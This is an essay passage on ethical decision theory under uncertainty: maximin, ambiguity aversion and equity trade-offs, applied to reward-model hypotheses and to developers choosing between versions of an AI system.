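A reward hypothesis, unlike a person, has no claim to be treated well. Suppose one answer has a value of 9 for each of 99 students and 1 for another student, while a duller answer has a value of 4 for all 100. The student who would get 1 can object to the first answer, and under maximin her objection is decisive. Now suppose there is only one student, and the first answer scores 9 under 99 of 100 equally likely hypotheses and 1 under the other. She has a 1% chance of being badly served, which she can weigh against her own 99% chance of being served well. A developer may still want to choose by the lowest score, but the reason can't be fairness to the hypothesis that produced it.

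One possible reason for caution is that an optimizer tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. In the earlier best-of-n example, the highest-scoring of ten equally good responses was overrated by about 1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 makes the estimate more accurate, so even someone with no aversion to risk would want to do it. But this reason only supports deducting about as much as the expected overestimate. It doesn't support always using the lowest score, and it doesn't apply to a response that wasn't selected for its high score.

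Another reason to apply a concave function to rewards is that some losses do more harm than equal gains do good. If bad advice makes a student miss an application deadline and lose a year of college, a drop in reward from 5 to 1 may matter more to her than a rise from 5 to 9. Bradley-Terry rewards come from comparisons between responses, so they may not reflect this difference. The function can bring them closer to her well-being. But if the scores already measure her well-being, including her attitude to risk, applying the function for this reason would count the same harm twice.

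A developer could accept both reasons and still be a utilitarian, because neither depends on how many people an answer affects, and neither implies anything about how to treat a student when everyone knows an answer would serve them badly.

### Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty

Some philosophers think caution is also permissible simply because the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2018) combines this kind of caution with concern for equality. It opens with the UK government's 2009 decision about whether to spend £1.2 billion preparing for a new strain of flu.

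Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, summarizes Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory as aiming to improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in people's prospects and in how their lives actually go. Rowe and Voorhoeve regard severe uncertainty as a burden that makes a person's prospects worse, and they consider aversion to it permissible but not required.

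To value a prospect, they use

α · (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) · (highest expected value),

where the two expected values use the least and most favorable probabilities that fit the evidence. A cautious person has an α above 0.5. In Jabarian's version of their main example, two patients, Ann and Bea, will go blind without treatment. Well-being is 50 for someone who is blind and 80 for someone who is cured. A treatment with a known 50% chance of success is worth 65 to Ann. If her chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, and α is 0.6, the treatment is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62.

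The theory therefore adds a new kind of inequality. If Ann gets the untested treatment and Bea gets the one with a known 50% chance, Ann's prospects are worse by 3. Applied to reward models, the theory would imply that a poorly measured group is already at a disadvantage, even if its true rewards are as high as everyone else's.

Uncertainty aversion and inequality aversion often favor the same choice. If a treatment will cure only one patient and nobody knows the chances of either being that patient, both favor giving each a smaller but certain improvement. They conflict when the choice is between a treatment that cures exactly one patient and a treatment that cures both or neither. Ann's and Bea's individual prospects are the same under both treatments, so the table shows only the value of the final distribution, with α = 0.6.

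| Treatment | Chances known to be 50% | Chances unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cures both or neither | 65 | 62 |
| Cures exactly one (square root across people) | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Cures exactly one (harmonic mean across people) | 61.5 | 61.5 |

When the chances are known, it is better for the patients to share the same fate under both degrees of inequality aversion. When the chances are unknown, someone who uses the square root prefers the treatment that is certain to leave one patient blind, because its overall result is predictable. Someone who uses the harmonic mean, which is more averse to inequality, still prefers the shared fate.

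Rowe and Voorhoeve permit either choice, depending on how strongly the decision-maker holds each attitude. This is perhaps too permissive, because on their own view everyone has a moral reason to care about inequality, but nobody has to be averse to uncertainty. It is hard to see how an attitude the doctor was free not to have could justify a certain loss to the patient who stays blind. Caution would be easier to defend here if Ann and Bea had both asked for it.

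### Choosing one step at a time

Jabarian objects that uncertainty aversion can lead a doctor to choose a worse treatment. In his example, Ann needs two doses. The doctor can use a familiar medicine or an unfamiliar one for each dose, and Jabarian represents the medicines as urns of red and black balls. The treatment works if the two draws match in color. The familiar urn is half red and half black, so two draws from it match 50% of the time. The unfamiliar urn has an unknown share p of red balls, so two draws from it, with the first ball put back, match with probability

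p² + (1 − p)².

This is never less than 50%, and it is 82% if p is 0.9. Using the unfamiliar medicine twice is therefore at least as good as using the familiar one twice, whatever the urn contains. Yet a doctor who avoids uncertainty at each step will use the familiar medicine both times. Jabarian adds that a doctor who foresees her own later caution may begin with the unfamiliar medicine and then switch, which is still not the best plan.

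The objection has less force if the doctor evaluates whole plans. Two draws from the unfamiliar urn match with a probability between 50% and 100%, so with α = 0.6 the plan scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the familiar urn. But she may abandon this plan if she reconsiders after the first draw. Suppose she has drawn a red ball and still regards almost any value of p as possible. The chance of drawing another red ball could then be anything from just above 0 to 1, so drawing again from the unfamiliar urn scores only about 0.4, and she switches to the familiar one. An AI system that recalculates its worst case at every step could also abandon the plan it had rated best.

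*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus with two draws from each urn, in which many subjects made the same choice and rejected the unfamiliar urn, although it was never worse. Caution about the final result can't explain this, so some apparent ambiguity aversion is probably a mistake about probabilities. The paper also reviews experiments in which people's choices tended to become more neutral towards ambiguity after group discussion. Both findings weaken Stefánsson's case for putting ambiguity aversion behind the veil, since he relies partly on how often reasonable people show it.

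### Equal protection and an unknown total

The conflict between equality and caution doesn't depend on Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* gives an example in which an earthquake threatens three buildings, and a planner has enough resources to fully protect two. The planner could protect two and leave the third to collapse, or split the resources equally, so that each building has a one-third chance of collapsing. The planner doesn't know whether the buildings would collapse together, which depends on factors such as the location of the epicenter.

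| Protection | Number of collapses | Expected number | Expected square of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings fully, one not at all | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds each, never collapse together | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds each, independent | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Two thirds each, always collapse together | 0 or 3 | 1 | 3 |

In 1980, Ralph Keeney proved a version of the conflict for independent risks. Making people's chances of survival more equal, while keeping the expected number of deaths the same, makes the total number of deaths more variable. A planner averse to catastrophes therefore has a reason to prefer unequal risks. Later work showed that the conflict can disappear if the risks aren't independent.

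*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* removes the assumption of independence and proves that one allocation is more equitable than another if and only if its total is at least as ambiguous. "More equitable" means that we can reach the allocation from the other by moving protection from better-protected people to worse-protected ones. "At least as ambiguous" means that the allocation allows every distribution of the total that the other allows.

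Any distribution of total losses that is possible under unequal protection is also possible under more equal protection. Suppose the planner draws lots to decide which two of the three buildings to protect fully. Each building then has a one-third chance of collapsing, as under equal protection, and exactly one still collapses. In general, randomly swapping people's positions evens out their individual chances without changing the total. To prove the other direction, the paper compares the cases in which losses coincide as much as possible. All three buildings can collapse together only as often as the safest one collapses, which is never under unequal protection and a third of the time under equal protection.

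The expected number of collapses is 1 in every row of the table, so a planner who cares only about that number is indifferent. A planner who also cares about the spread of the total, perhaps because three collapses would overwhelm the hospitals, does face the conflict. If the harm is the square of the number of collapses and α is 0.6, equal protection has a harm of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 1 for leaving one building unprotected.

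The paper proves that a planner who uses this rule will sometimes prefer a less equitable allocation unless they look only at the best case or have no aversion to spread in the total, meaning that they consider a toss-up between no collapses and two at least as good as exactly one. In a numerical example, three people have death probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. As the planner gradually brings all three to 50%, the worst-case expected square of the number of deaths rises from 2.9 to 4.5, while the best case stays at 2.5.

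Two assumptions limit what the model implies. First, a given amount of protection saves the same expected number of buildings wherever it goes. If the first layer of protection did the most good, spreading it evenly would reduce the expected number of collapses, and the case for equality would be stronger. Second, the model measures equity only by people's chances beforehand, so drawing lots can satisfy it by giving every building the same chance of collapse while keeping the total number of collapses certain, even though one building still collapses.

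Developers could face this choice when one assistant serves several groups. Suppose one version is certain to serve two groups well and a third badly, while another has a one-third chance of serving each group badly. If the second version's risk comes from a single reward model, its errors may well affect all three groups at once. A developer who is averse to failing every group at once would then have a reason to release the first version, and the third group would be served badly because of that caution.
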